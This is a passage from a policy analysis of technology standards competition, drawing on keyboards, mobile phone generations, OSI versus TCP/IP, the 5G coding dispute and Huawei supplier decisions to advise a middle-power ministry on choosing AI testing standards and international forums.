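Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with the worse option. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Klemperer notes that Liebowitz and Margolis reject the usual account of it. Farrell and Simcoe point out that the experiment that would settle the argument, giving an early lead to a technology chosen at random, is hard to run. A ministry should estimate the cost of lock-in in each case and not assume that it is always large.

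Countries can also fail to agree on any standard. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call this splintering, meaning that several small networks survive although everyone would be better off on one. The fax machine was invented in 1843, but incompatible systems held it back until a common standard arrived in the late 1970s. In the 1990s, two equally good but incompatible designs for fast modems slowed adoption until the ITU issued a third, which the market settled on. Each camp could accept the ITU's design more easily than its rival's. Middle powers that don't own any of the competing standards are well placed to propose a similar compromise.

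### The sum, with invented numbers

A hypothetical country has to choose between standards A and B. A scores 5 for fit with the country's laws, language and institutions, and B scores 8. Matching other countries adds 10 times the share of the country's trade that is with users of the same standard. Users of A account for 30% of the country's trade, users of B for 20%, and countries that have not yet decided for the other 50%. All scores are totals over the same period, say ten years, so that one-off costs can be included in the sum.

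| Situation | Country uses A | Country uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| All the undecided choose A | 5 + 8 = 13 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| All the undecided choose B | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
| All the undecided choose A, and a country already on B can switch for 4 | 13 − 4 = 9 | 10 |
| The same, but the country keeps B and adds a crosswalk | not needed | 10 + 5.6 − 2 = 13.6 |

On today's figures, B scores 10 and A scores 8. A leads by 1 on trade because more of the country's trade is with users of A, but B leads by 3 on fit.

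The undecided half can overturn that result. If they all go to A, a country that has not yet chosen should pick A, by 13 to 10. If they all go to B, it should pick B, by 15 to 8. A country that must choose now and can never change should pick A only if the chance that the undecided go to A is above 70%. That is a high bar, so B is the safer choice unless there is strong evidence that the undecided will choose A.

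Now suppose the country has already chosen B when the undecided countries go to A. It gets 10, but would have got 13 if it had chosen A at the start. Switching would raise its score by 3 but cost 4, so it sensibly stays with B. This is lock-in. A government that has trained its testers on B and written B into its contracts may look stubborn from outside when it is staying because switching would cost more than it would gain.

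A new adopter prefers A when A's lead in trade share, multiplied by the value of matching, exceeds B's lead in fit. In this example, that takes a lead of 30 percentage points. A country already using B also has to recover the switching cost, so it switches only if A leads by 70 points. If A has 80% and B has 20%, the 60-point lead is enough for a new adopter to choose A but not for a country using B to switch. Two countries with identical laws and trade could therefore use different standards only because one of them decided earlier.

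A crosswalk between the two standards changes the result more than anything else in the example. It costs 2 to build and recovers 70% of the trade benefit with A's users. When A has 80% of the trade, that benefit is 8, so the crosswalk recovers 5.6. The country keeps B, which fits it better, and ends up with 13.6, slightly more than if it had picked A at the start. B with a crosswalk beats A in both cases, so the country no longer needs to guess what undecided countries will do.

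That result depends on how much of the benefit the crosswalk recovers and when the country pays for it. If the crosswalk recovered only half the benefit, the country would get 12 and would have done better choosing A from the beginning. The crosswalk would have to recover 62.5% to break even with that choice. While A has only 30% of the trade, the crosswalk would bring in 2.1 and cost 2, so a ministry could wait to see which standard the undecided countries choose before paying for it.

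Converters also affect other countries. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that the availability of converters can make the overall outcome worse. Economides, in *The Economics of Networks*, explains that some buyers will then choose the "inferior" technology with a converter. In the example, a newcomer gains 0.6 by choosing B with a crosswalk instead of A alone, but A's users lose a full member of their network and get at most a partial one. Farrell and Saloner add that a firm that controls one of the technologies may have an incentive to make conversion expensive. A ministry that relies on a crosswalk to a framework should therefore check who can revise that framework, and how often.

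The result depends more on the value of matching than on any other number here. If the undecided countries choose A, a newcomer prefers A to plain B only if the multiplier is above 5, and a country already on B switches only if it is above about 11.7. The invented value of 10 falls between the two, so the choice in this example depends on whether a country has already adopted B. A country that trades little, or trades in things the standard hardly affects, can choose on fit alone, without forecasting what others will do.

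### What the mobile phone contests showed

Second-generation mobile phones, the first digital ones, allow a comparison of four governments or groups of governments. Two technologies dominated. GSM, a European design, divides each radio channel into time slots that phones take in turn, a method called TDMA. CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm developed for phones, lets many handsets transmit at once on the same frequencies and separates their signals by code.

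In the early 1980s the Nordic countries shared one analogue mobile phone system, while Britain, France, West Germany and Italy each chose a different one, so a phone bought in Paris did not work in Munich. European telephone administrations set up a group in 1982 to design a common digital system. France and West Germany backed one type of radio design and most of the others wanted another, until the two gave way in 1987. Operators from 13 countries signed an agreement that September to open networks in 1991, and a European directive reserved the same frequencies in every member state. Finland had the first commercial network in July 1991, and by 2004 the common system, GSM, had a billion subscribers worldwide.

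No single European country could have done that, because each made up only a minority of the others' trade. By committing together, they turned the undecided share into a known one. For this reason, the 1987 agreement mattered as much as the engineering. It named a year that manufacturers could plan for. It also shows that power doesn't fully explain outcomes, since two of the largest countries gave up their preferred design in return for a common market.

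The United States let its operators choose, and they split between GSM, CDMA and another time-slot (TDMA) system. Farrell and Simcoe describe the wider contest between CDMA and TDMA as a stalemate in which both won a significant share. That overstates CDMA's share of users, since its networks had roughly 200 million subscribers when GSM reached a billion. CDMA's engineering fared better. The third-generation system that succeeded GSM uses code division, so countries that had followed Europe's standard got much of the rival technology ten years later. They lost little by choosing the larger network, because its standard could adopt better technology.

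Japan instead built its own standard, PDC. Its operators opened PDC networks in 1993, and at the peak nearly 80 million people used them. No foreign operator built one. Callers at home hardly noticed, because nearly everyone they wanted to reach was on a Japanese network. The domestic market was also large enough to support several handset makers and some of the most advanced phone services of the time. But because the manufacturers designed for a standard used only in Japan, they sold few phones abroad, while Nokia, Ericsson and Motorola sold GSM phones around the world.

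The Japanese case shows that the value of matching other countries depends on whose trade is counted. Matching was worth little to callers but a lot to exporters, so a telecoms ministry that counts callers and an industry ministry that counts exporters will reach opposite conclusions. Japan's operator NTT DoCoMo applied this lesson to the third generation, developing the radio system with European manufacturers and opening the first such network in October 2001. Switching then cost almost nothing extra because operators had to replace their equipment anyway.

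South Korea, which had a smaller market than Japan, made a bolder choice. In 1991 its state electronics research institute, ETRI, agreed to develop CDMA equipment with Qualcomm, and in 1993 the government made CDMA the country's only digital standard, although no commercial CDMA network existed anywhere. Korea's commercial network opened in January 1996, one of the first in the world, and by the end of 1999 the country had more than 20 million mobile subscribers.

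The calculation above makes Korea's choice of CDMA look reckless, since trade in CDMA equipment was close to zero and GSM was already spreading, but it leaves out what Korea gained as an early adopter. Klemperer notes that firms promoting incompatible networks compete to win pivotal early adopters, and Qualcomm needed a whole country to prove that its system worked. Korean engineers helped build the system, and Samsung and LG became serious manufacturers. Korean firms then paid Qualcomm royalties of more than 5% of the price of each handset, and Korea's competition regulator fined the company about $200 million in 2009 and about $850 million in 2016 over its commercial terms. Samsung also had to make GSM phones, because most of the world's customers used GSM.

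A country that does not lead can get good terms by committing early to a supplier that needs it. It should write those terms down before it commits, including what happens to prices once its networks depend on the technology. Such chances are rare, and Korea's success does not show how other early commitments would have turned out.

### The official standard that lost

The contest over computer network standards went differently, because most governments ended up on the losing side. In 1977 British computer industry representatives, with American and French support, proposed that ISO write open standards for networks. They wanted to let smaller firms compete with IBM and the state telephone monopolies, as *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts. The project became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). American researchers funded by the US Defense Department designed its rival, TCP/IP,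 the pair of protocols that today's internet runs on.

The European Community, national governments on three continents and large manufacturers including IBM backed OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), governments of almost every country opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. The United States also shifted toward OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy computers that used OSI after August 1990.

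Government support for OSI did not lead to the expected products, although a forecaster in 1988 who counted the governments backing it would have given it far more than a 70% chance of success. Anyone with an interest could join OSI's committees, and hundreds of engineers did, arguing over matters as small as the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". Computer engineers and telephone engineers could not agree on how data should travel, so they put both methods into the standard, which made it larger and harder to build. Russell also describes IBM's delegates as skilled at steering discussions towards the company's interests.

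Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) explain in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that the group in charge of internet standards required working software with each proposal, whereas OSI aimed for complete specifications before anyone had implemented them. The Defense Department's research network switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, and its researchers had to follow or lose their connection. The department also paid for versions of TCP/IP in popular operating systems. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards were arranging their work by email that ran on TCP/IP. The OSI purchasing mandates faded on both sides of the Atlantic.

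Participants disagree about how much the committees were to blame. In *OSI*, a mailing-list post about Russell's article, the engineer Chiappa (2013) called the history fairly accurate but thought it gave too much attention to the standards process. He argued that TCP/IP already had users and that a bigger network is more useful to join. The two explanations support each other, because TCP/IP's installed base grew every year the committees spent arguing.

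The case only partly supports Krasner's argument. The strongest state's technology won, but its government had ordered its own agencies to buy the alternative. The United States exerted its power through research funding that had produced usable software years earlier, and the alternative's diplomatic support could not make up for its lack of products.

A government that does not lead should distinguish between endorsing a standard and using it. OSI's backers were "undecided" in the sense of the example, despite their declared support, because hardly any of them had a working network on it. Governments should likewise count the signatories of an AI declaration as undecided until their regulators and hospitals use the common tests. The mandates also seem to have been written the wrong way. A rule that required equipment to connect with other suppliers' products, but left the choice of protocol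 open, would have served the same goal and still worked after OSI failed.

Although the larger OSI project failed, its standard for digital certificates, X.509, still underpins security on the internet. A country that had put its experts into that part of the work would have helped shape a standard used worldwide.

### Why safety tests follow a different sum

When countries test AI differently, the loss is mainly the cost of repeated testing. Büthe and Mattli give a good example from cars. American and European regulators use different standards for crash-test dummies, specifying different heights, weights and sensor positions, although both took part in agreeing on a common "World Side Impact Dummy" in 2004. Manufacturers of cars and airbags therefore run at least two sets of tests, even though the cars drive equally well on both continents.

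Repeated testing is expensive. Büthe and Mattli cite an estimate that differing standards cost the United States $20–40 billion in lost sales in 1998. But a country gains little from each further government that adopts the same test, so there is only weak pressure for countries to converge on one standard and less reason to worry about choosing too early.

If matching is worth 2 instead of 10 in the invented example, B wins today by 8.4 to 5.6. B would still win by 8.4 to 6.6 if all the undecided chose A, and by 8 to 7 even if every trading partner used A. Fit decides the result in each case, and a crosswalk that costs 2 would recover only about 1.1. When matching is worth this little, a ministry should pick the test that measures what matters to its own patients and put its effort into accepting foreign results from tests that measure the same thing.

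Small markets are an exception. Suppose a repeat trial costs a seller $1.5 million. A company that expects to earn $20 million in a country will pay for the trial, but one that expects to earn $1 million will stay away, leaving that country's hospitals without the product. A mismatch then costs the second country the product's full value, so its multiplier may be nearer 10 than 2. This is why it makes sense for Singapore to rely on device approvals from five foreign regulators. Indonesia can insist on its own tests for longer before sellers give up.

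When a country chooses a standard for how well it fits local conditions, sellers have a reason to exaggerate that fit. In 1986 a Japanese consumer-safety body adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, at the request of Japan's young ski industry. Büthe and Mattli report that the official reason was that Japanese snow was different. Some claims of this kind about AI are sound, since a program trained on one population's X-rays can do worse on another's. A ministry can check such a claim by asking for the program's error rates on local patients.

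For the most capable AI models, matching other countries may no longer be just a coordination problem. Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* separates standards that solve coordination problems from those that deal with harm to outsiders, such as pollution. The second kind resembles the prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A shared phone standard needs no enforcement, because a country that leaves it cuts itself off. Countries have less reason to stick to a shared rule on testing frontier models. If a government lets a developer skip a costly test for whether its model helps people attack banks, the developer saves money, while many of the banks at risk are abroad. Countries that agree on a rule can therefore still have strong reasons to apply it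 loosely, so they need some way to check on each other, which a coordination game doesn't require.

An AI program that reads X-rays is between the two, because a bad one mostly harms patients in the country that allowed it. That country's health ministry therefore has its own reason to test properly, whatever other governments do.

The older economics does apply fully to safety requirements inside the standards that let AI systems connect. Bucknall and colleagues study the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) use outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it now supports more than 170,000 tools. About 15 months after the launch, it had over 70,000 potential servers, the programs that offer those tools. The internet took about two decades to reach that many connected machines. Each new tool makes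 MCP more attractive to agent builders, which is an indirect network effect of the kind Klemperer describes.

The internet's security record is discouraging. Its designers built it for a small community of researchers who trusted each other, and they gave security a low priority. In November 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disabled more than 6,000 computers. More secure protocols came later but spread slowly, because each user gained little from adopting them until most others had. Bucknall and colleagues expect agent protocols to accumulate the same security problems if their developers leave security until later. They also note that a few people and companies make most of the decisions about these protocols. They consider the comparison with the internet imperfect, since private companies built MCP in months while the internet was developed over decades with public money.

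A hospital that connects a scheduling agent to its patient records through MCP will depend on how the protocol handles identity, permissions and logging. Once thousands of suppliers have built on one method for agents to prove their identity, changing it would mean persuading all of them to move together, which is far harder than revising a test's pass mark. A middle power that cares about this has the most influence while the protocol is still changing, and it has to persuade a foundation that American companies set up.

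## Telling the standard apart from the supplier in 5G

Companies from China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States jointly wrote the standard for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and operators around the world use it. Governments still argued over 5G for years, but mostly about whose equipment to buy. Several countries that barred the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from their networks run those networks on specifications Huawei's engineers helped draft. A health ministry likewise has to decide which AI tests to use and, separately, whose AI products to allow.

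### How one industry body came to write the standard

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks. Standards organisations founded it in December 1998 to design third-generation systems, and its partners now come from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India (Rowshan, Qiu and colleagues, *Channel Coding Toward 6G*, 2024). The ITU sets performance targets for each generation, as it did for 5G in 2015, and 3GPP works out how to meet them. A rival project, 3GPP2, developed CDMA technology until 2013. By the time work on 5G began in earnest, 3GPP had no serious competitor.

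Companies do most of the work of developing 5G standards. A company joins through one of seven partner organisations, sends engineers to meetings and submits written proposals, which working groups refine until they reach consensus. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours industry-led standards, counted only five technical votes in two years, one of them cancelled. Members must attend meetings to keep their right to vote, and ITIF puts the cost of sending an engineer at about $300,000 a year.

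That price keeps the number of authors small. Six companies (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) wrote 54% of the contributions between 2016 and October 2023, though they make up about 1% of the members, according to PYMNTS. Of the 710 members ITIF counted, two came from Africa. Southeast Asia has no partner organisation, so a company from Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia has to join through another region's. Operators in those countries can still download the finished standard for free, and several manufacturers compete to sell equipment that meets it.

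### The contest over error-correcting codes

The hardest argument over 5G concerned channel coding, in which the sender adds redundant bits that the receiver uses to find and correct errors picked up over the air. The simplest code sends every bit three times and has the receiver take the majority, which corrects one error in each group of three but triples the traffic. Better codes correct more errors with fewer added bits. 3G and 4G networks used turbo codes for data, but engineers doubted that these could keep up with 5G's speeds.

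Two alternatives had strong backers. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, already used in digital television and Wi-Fi, attach many small checks to the data, each covering only a few bits. The receiver can run these checks at the same time, which makes LDPC codes fast on large blocks of data. Polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan invented, combine the bits so that some positions become almost error-proof and others nearly useless, then carry data only in the good positions. The receiver has to work through the bits one after another, which requires heavy processing when blocks are long, according to ABI Research's *5G NR coding schemes*. Short messages require much less processing.

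At a meeting in Gothenburg in August 2016, companies split into three camps. Qualcomm, Nokia, Samsung and Intel wanted LDPC for data, and so did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo. Huawei, China Mobile, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom supported polar codes. Ericsson, LG and NEC wanted to combine LDPC with turbo codes. Ericsson's group repeated its case in Lisbon that October, in a proposal that Orange and Sony also signed. *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (3GPP, 2016) warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which nobody had yet built into a commercial product, and questioned whether LDPC alone could be flexible enough.

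The Lisbon meeting chose LDPC for large blocks of data and left the choice for small blocks open. The next meeting, in Nevada in November, chose LDPC for small blocks too, and polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone when and how to receive its data. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by Signals Research Group, an analyst firm that attended, called the result "an agreement of sorts".

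Huang also explained that a proposal needed more than 71% of the votes to pass. A group with 30% could therefore block any proposal, so neither Huawei's allies nor Qualcomm's could expect to win a vote against determined opposition. Either side could delay 5G, but nobody would have earned anything from a late standard.

### Why the patent holders accepted a split

A company whose patented invention is part of a standard can charge everyone who uses the standard. Patent owners collect mainly from phone makers, because phones bring in about $400 billion a year and network equipment only $25–30 billion (Morris, 2019, *Huawei Has Billions Riding on Claim to Be 5G Patents Powerhouse*). Qualcomm's licensing business earned $5.2 billion in its 2018 financial year. The owners of LDPC patents could therefore expect payment for every 5G phone, whoever built the network it connected to.

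The same was true of polar codes, although the control channel carries far less data. A phone has to read the control messages before it can receive anything else, so every 5G phone needs both codes. Huawei had bought Arıkan's technology and built a strong patent position around it. One of Morris's sources called the split a "Solomon-like decision". Another told him of an unwritten understanding that no company may dominate a standard, and expected Huawei to end up with 8–10% of 5G, like the other large contributors. Both sources are anonymous, but the estimate fits a process in which a large minority can block a decision.

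Unlike Ericsson, Huawei made phones as well as networks, so it paid other companies' royalties while collecting its own. This gave it another reason to want moderate fees. The two companies later agreed to license their essential patents to each other, as Computer Weekly reported in *Huawei, Ericsson ink long-term patent cross-licensing agreement*.

Engineers and political critics explain the 5G coding decision differently. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026), a technical paper, attributes it to performance, energy efficiency and cost efficiency, with each code chosen for the conditions that suit it. *Integrity, Quality and Secure IP Rights Are Standard-Essential* (2019), published by IPWatchdog, a site that campaigns for strong patent rights, called the political battle "unprecedented" and used it as evidence that China had politicised standard-setting. The critics rely heavily on the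 example of Lenovo, which supported LDPC in Gothenburg and Lisbon and then polar codes in Nevada. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, later wrote that Chinese companies should unite and not let outsiders play them off against one another.

The engineers explain the result better, since the split matches what each code does well, but the critics are right that national loyalty entered the process. Huang insisted that companies had argued about technology and their own interests, but he also confirmed that Huawei and Lenovo had discussed their differences between the two meetings. Yet the camps in Gothenburg did not follow national lines. The LDPC camp included Chinese firms, and the polar camp included European operators. ITIF, which worries about Chinese bloc voting, considers such conflicts rare in 3GPP and notes that this one damaged Huawei's reputation.

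### Why rivals stayed with one standard

The main reason is money. Ericsson's *How industry structure created a mobile miracle* estimates that manufacturers of networks, phones and chips spend more than €300 billion on research and development for each generation, and says they are willing to do so because of the size of the global market. Ericsson profits from a single standard and uses the figure to argue for one. But China had tried the alternative at its own expense, promoting a home-grown third-generation system, TD-SCDMA, that never became a major global standard. According to Morris, China then shifted from developing technology in isolation to seeking influence over the international standard.

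Working relationships also helped. 3GPP's list of papers for the Lisbon meeting shows Huawei, Ericsson and Qualcomm jointly proposing how phones should measure and report connection quality, in the same week that they disagreed over coding. Ericsson had also joined Intel and Qualcomm in a proposal on the basic design of LDPC while still asking for turbo codes. Nokia praises delegates from competing companies for putting the common specification ahead of their employers' positions. Its examples include a Samsung delegate who brokered a compromise on how phones aim their signals and a Huawei expert who assembled 3GPP's 5G submission to the ITU.

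Washington tested this arrangement in 2019, when it restricted American companies from dealing with Huawei and others on its Entity List, an export blacklist. The White House then issued licences that let companies keep working with blacklisted firms in standards bodies, according to RCR Wireless, a trade news site. American officials could accept this because Huawei would have written more of the next release of the standard if Qualcomm's engineers had stayed out of every meeting Huawei attended.

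The same pattern continues with 6G. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), a draft for a February meeting in Gothenburg, takes LDPC and polar codes as its starting point. ZTE, a Chinese company under American suspicion for more than a decade, moderated the discussion.

### What four countries bought

Singapore never formally banned a supplier. Its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, offered licences for two nationwide networks and judged the bids on security, resilience, coverage and price. It made its final awards in June 2020. Singtel chose Ericsson, while StarHub and M1, which had bid together, chose Nokia. The minister in charge, S. Iswaran, said the government had excluded nobody and had set out its requirements for performance, security and resilience. Huawei kept a small role as a supplier to TPG, which had won only the right to build local networks.

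Japan made rules that excluded Chinese suppliers without naming them. In December 2018 its ministries agreed to consider supply-chain security risks when buying computer and telecoms equipment, and the government's spokesman said the policy was not aimed at particular companies. When the communications ministry gave four operators 5G frequencies in April 2019, it attached conditions on supply-chain security based on that agreement. None of the four built its main 5G network with Huawei or ZTE. NTT Docomo and Rakuten relied largely on Japanese suppliers such as NEC, and KDDI chose Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. SoftBank, which had the most to change because it had used Huawei and ZTE in its 4G network, chose Ericsson and Nokia in May 2019.

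Japan later made its policy more formal. A 2020 law offered tax breaks for 5G equipment that met criteria for security and reliable supply. A 2022 economic security law gave the government power to screen important equipment before telecoms companies and other infrastructure operators install it, and screening began in 2024.

Indonesia let its operators choose their suppliers, and they buy from both Chinese and European manufacturers. Telkomsel, the largest, launched the country's first commercial 5G service in May 2021 and uses equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia. The government also treated Huawei as a security partner, and in 2019 the national cybersecurity agency signed an agreement with the company to train Indonesian specialists. A February 2026 trade agreement now puts some pressure on this approach by requiring Jakarta to consult Washington about risky 5G and 6G suppliers,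 though Priyandita and Lebang (2026) point out in *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* that Washington has no formal veto.

Malaysia changed course twice. In 2019 the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, said Malaysia would use Huawei's technology as much as possible and had few secrets worth spying on. In 2021 a later government decided to build a single state-owned network, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), from which all operators would buy capacity. Chinese companies took part in DNB's tender, but Ericsson won the contract, worth about 11 billion ringgit ($2.65 billion). DNB said Ericsson had scored best on technical merit and price.

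Malaysia's operators disliked depending on a state monopoly, and in 2023 the next government announced a second network. In November 2024 the regulator chose the operator U Mobile to build it, and U Mobile picked Huawei and ZTE as its suppliers. Malaysia therefore has one 5G network with European equipment and another with Chinese equipment. The same phones work on both because both follow 3GPP's specifications.

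### Price, security, old equipment and outside pressure

Price is the most commonly assumed motive, but the evidence for it is mixed. ITIF repeats an allegation that Huawei once underbid its competitors by 60%, at a price too low to cover the cost of parts. Chinese equipment clearly appeals to operators with tight budgets, such as Indonesia's. But in Malaysia, the only case here with a public account of a large tender, the buyer said the European bid was cheaper. Singapore's and Japan's operators did not publish the competing offers, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra, if anything, the operators paid to avoid Huawei.

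Existing equipment gives operators a strong reason to stay with a supplier. Most launched 5G by adding new radios to their 4G networks, which is simplest when the same company made both. This helps to explain the choices of operators in Indonesia, where Huawei and ZTE were already large suppliers. It cannot explain why SoftBank left its suppliers when staying would have been easier. Singapore required new networks that could work without 4G, so existing equipment limited its operators' choice of supplier less than it did for most.

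Japan provides the best evidence for a security motive because the government wrote security conditions into the licences, and SoftBank then accepted the cost of changing supplier. Singapore's evidence is weaker. Security counted in the regulator's assessment, but Ericsson and Nokia might have won without it, and the operators also had commercial reasons to want suppliers that American sanctions could not cut off from chips. In Indonesia, suspicion of foreign spying extends to American allies as well as China. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that Australian intelligence had targeted the Indonesian president's phone in 2009.

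Outside pressure is easiest to document in Malaysia. The Financial Times reported in May 2023 that the American and European Union envoys had written to the government, warning of risks to security and foreign investment if it reopened the way to Huawei. Malaysia went ahead despite the warnings. Japan's decisions fit what Washington wanted from an ally, but Japan also has its own security worries about China, and either motive would have produced the same rule. Public evidence of pressure from Beijing comes mostly from other countries. In December 2019 China's ambassador to Germany warned of consequences if Berlin excluded Huawei, and mentioned German car sales in China.

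### Were the bans about security or trade?

China's government and Huawei have described the bans as protectionism with security as the excuse. Donald Trump strengthened their argument in May 2019, when he called Huawei very dangerous but said in the same remarks that a trade deal might include it, which made the security threat look like a bargaining chip. Huawei's critics also lacked public proof of sabotage. Britain's official review of the company's products reported serious engineering flaws in March 2019, but did not attribute them to the Chinese state.

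One weakness of the protectionist explanation is that the United States had no company to protect in the main market. ITIF notes that no American competitor matches Huawei's range, so the sales went largely to Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Protection is a more plausible motive in Japan, where NEC and Fujitsu make network equipment. ITIF cites both an immediate security risk from a rival's equipment and a longer-term risk to American economic strength. It also recommends that Washington finance telecoms projects abroad, and cites an American-backed bid in Ethiopia that beat a Chinese-backed one. Security and trade both motivated American policy, at least, and a middle power should expect both to play some part in a request to drop a supplier.

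Testing could not settle the dispute. In July 2020, Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The next month, Huawei's 5G equipment passed a security assessment that 3GPP and the operators' association GSMA had drawn up for network equipment from any manufacturer, but Britain did not reconsider. Governments were worried about what a manufacturer might put in a later software update if Chinese law compelled it, and testing the existing equipment could not rule that out.

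Different people should therefore answer questions about the standard and questions about the supplier. Engineers can judge whether a base station meets its specification, but ministers have to make and defend the decision to trust the supplier and its government, which depends on how they expect both to behave in future.

### Applying the distinction to AI

A health ministry could require every maker of software for reading chest X-rays to report errors by the same international method, and still allow hospitals to buy only from countries it trusts. Or it could let hospitals buy American, Chinese and European programs and test them all with a method it designed itself. It could also use one power's test for every country's products. Membership of a standards committee does not commit a country to buy from its fellow members. Japan worked alongside Huawei in 3GPP, for example, but this did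 not commit SoftBank to buy Huawei's equipment.

Governments benefit from keeping decisions about standards and suppliers in separate rules. If a ministry writes its distrust of a supplier into a test, for example by adding a requirement that only one country's companies can meet, engineers at home and abroad will stop trusting the test. If it restricts the supplier openly instead, it can lift or extend the restriction when relations change without altering the test. Japan's 2018 policy took a middle course by setting general security criteria without naming any supplier. This is easier diplomatically, but excluded companies cannot find out exactly what they would have to change.

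Keeping the standard separate from the supplier will be harder in AI, partly because AI has no equivalent of 3GPP, the only body writing the 5G standard. A company that dislikes one AI committee can take its proposals to another, and a government can set up its own. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point to more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and report that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

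The dispute over Huawei did not split the 5G standard because suppliers shared a radio interface. AI tests have no equivalent, so a dispute over suppliers can spread to the test itself. Chinese and American tests already have political content, as China's question bank and NIST's plans for Chinese models show. A ministry that borrows either country's test will adopt some of that country's view of the other's products.

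The 2016 compromise would also be difficult to repeat in AI evaluation. 3GPP could satisfy both camps by putting each one's patents into every phone, but nobody collects a royalty when a hospital measures how many tuberculosis cases an AI program misses. A committee that wants rival companies to accept a common test can therefore offer them little beyond fewer repeat tests.

In daily practice, the largest difference between 5G and AI is how quickly the product changes. A base station stays in place for years, and 3GPP groups changes to the standard into numbered releases that operators can plan around. An AI developer may change the model behind a hospital's assistant every month, sometimes without telling the hospital. Test results then go out of date quickly, so even where everyone agrees on the test, the ministry has to rely on an AI supplier more than on a 5G supplier to report changes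 and keep old versions available.

Some developers reduce this dependence by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep running the version it tested even if the developer, or the developer's government, withdraws the service. The hospital would still need somebody to fix faults, but it would not lose its assistant overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. A ministry buying from a power it does not fully trust could therefore ask for a copy that runs on local machines and require a fresh test before anyone installs a new version.

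## Choosing the international body to work through

AI has no single main standards body like 3GPP in mobile telecoms, so a health ministry that wants other countries to test X-ray software the way it does can take its proposal to at least half a dozen bodies. Their members, voting rules and costs differ, and a proposal that fails in one might pass easily in another.

### What counts as forum-shopping

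Forum-shopping means taking an issue to the international body most likely to give the outcome one wants. It is possible only where several bodies cover the same subject and none outranks the others. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, call such a group of bodies a "regime complex". They expect governments to choose a body based on how easy it is to enter, who belongs to it and which other issues governments can link to their own there.

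States have fought over the ownership of seeds and other plant genetic material in several international bodies. In 1983 developing countries used the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is open to every state, to declare this material the common heritage of mankind. The United States and, to a lesser extent, the European Union wanted patents, so they pursued them in the trade talks that created the WTO, where they could offer access to their markets in return. Developing countries then wrote a claim to a share of the profits into the 1992 biodiversity convention. The convention and the WTO have broadly the same members, but environment ministries dominated one set of talks and trade ministries the other, so the same governments signed rules with conflicting aims. Indonesia, where five institutions share responsibility for medical AI, could accidentally do the same if each sent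 its own delegate to international talks.

Trade lawyers use "forum-shopping" more narrowly, to mean a government's choice between taking a complaint to the WTO and taking it to a regional tribunal. Precedent affects that choice. A country that hopes to use a ruling against many partners will go to the WTO, while one that fears becoming the next defendant may prefer a ruling that affects only its neighbours. A ministry proposing an AI test faces a similar choice, because its own exporters may later have to pass that test.

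Morse and Keohane (2014) describe two more confrontational moves in *Contested multilateralism*. One is regime shifting, a term they borrow from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in which governments that cannot change one body's rules take the issue to another existing body and use it to challenge those rules. Their clearest case is the campaign for stronger patents. In the 1980s American companies wanted tougher rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization, but each country had one vote there and developing countries wanted weaker rules. Rich countries moved the negotiation to the trade talks, which developing countries expected to deal mainly with counterfeit goods. Those talks produced the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, and countries that refused it would have lost the tariff cuts that came with membership.

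Competitive regime creation means founding a new body to challenge an old one. Morse and Keohane's definition requires the new body's rules to conflict with the existing rules or significantly change them. WAICO does not yet meet that requirement because it has not written any standards, though it otherwise looks like an example.

Forum-shopping means moving a proposal between bodies in search of an easier majority. Japan takes part in SC 42, the ITU, the OECD and the International Network, but taking part in several bodies is not in itself forum-shopping.

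Threatening to leave can be enough to change a body's rules, but only if the government has an alternative and the other members believe it will go. Morse and Keohane expect the existing body to adapt in that case, unless a member that can block changes prefers the old rules. According to *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, setting up or switching to a rival body can even improve cooperation in the long run, because taking on that burden convinces the other side that the dissatisfied governments are serious. To make such a threat, a country with a handful of AI specialists needs partners or a market that sellers badly want to keep.

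### Who gets a vote, and what a seat costs

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | What it asks of a small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Governments; companies can join as paying members | Usually consensus; one vote per government if members do vote | Officials and engineers at meetings over a four-year study period |
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | One vote each; a draft needs two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against | One or two experts per document, for about three years |
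| 3GPP | Companies, through seven partner organisations | Usually consensus; 71% if members do vote | A company willing to spend about $300,000 a year per engineer |
| IETF, which maintains the internet's protocols | Individuals | "Rough consensus", without formal votes | Engineers with the time to build a reputation over several years |

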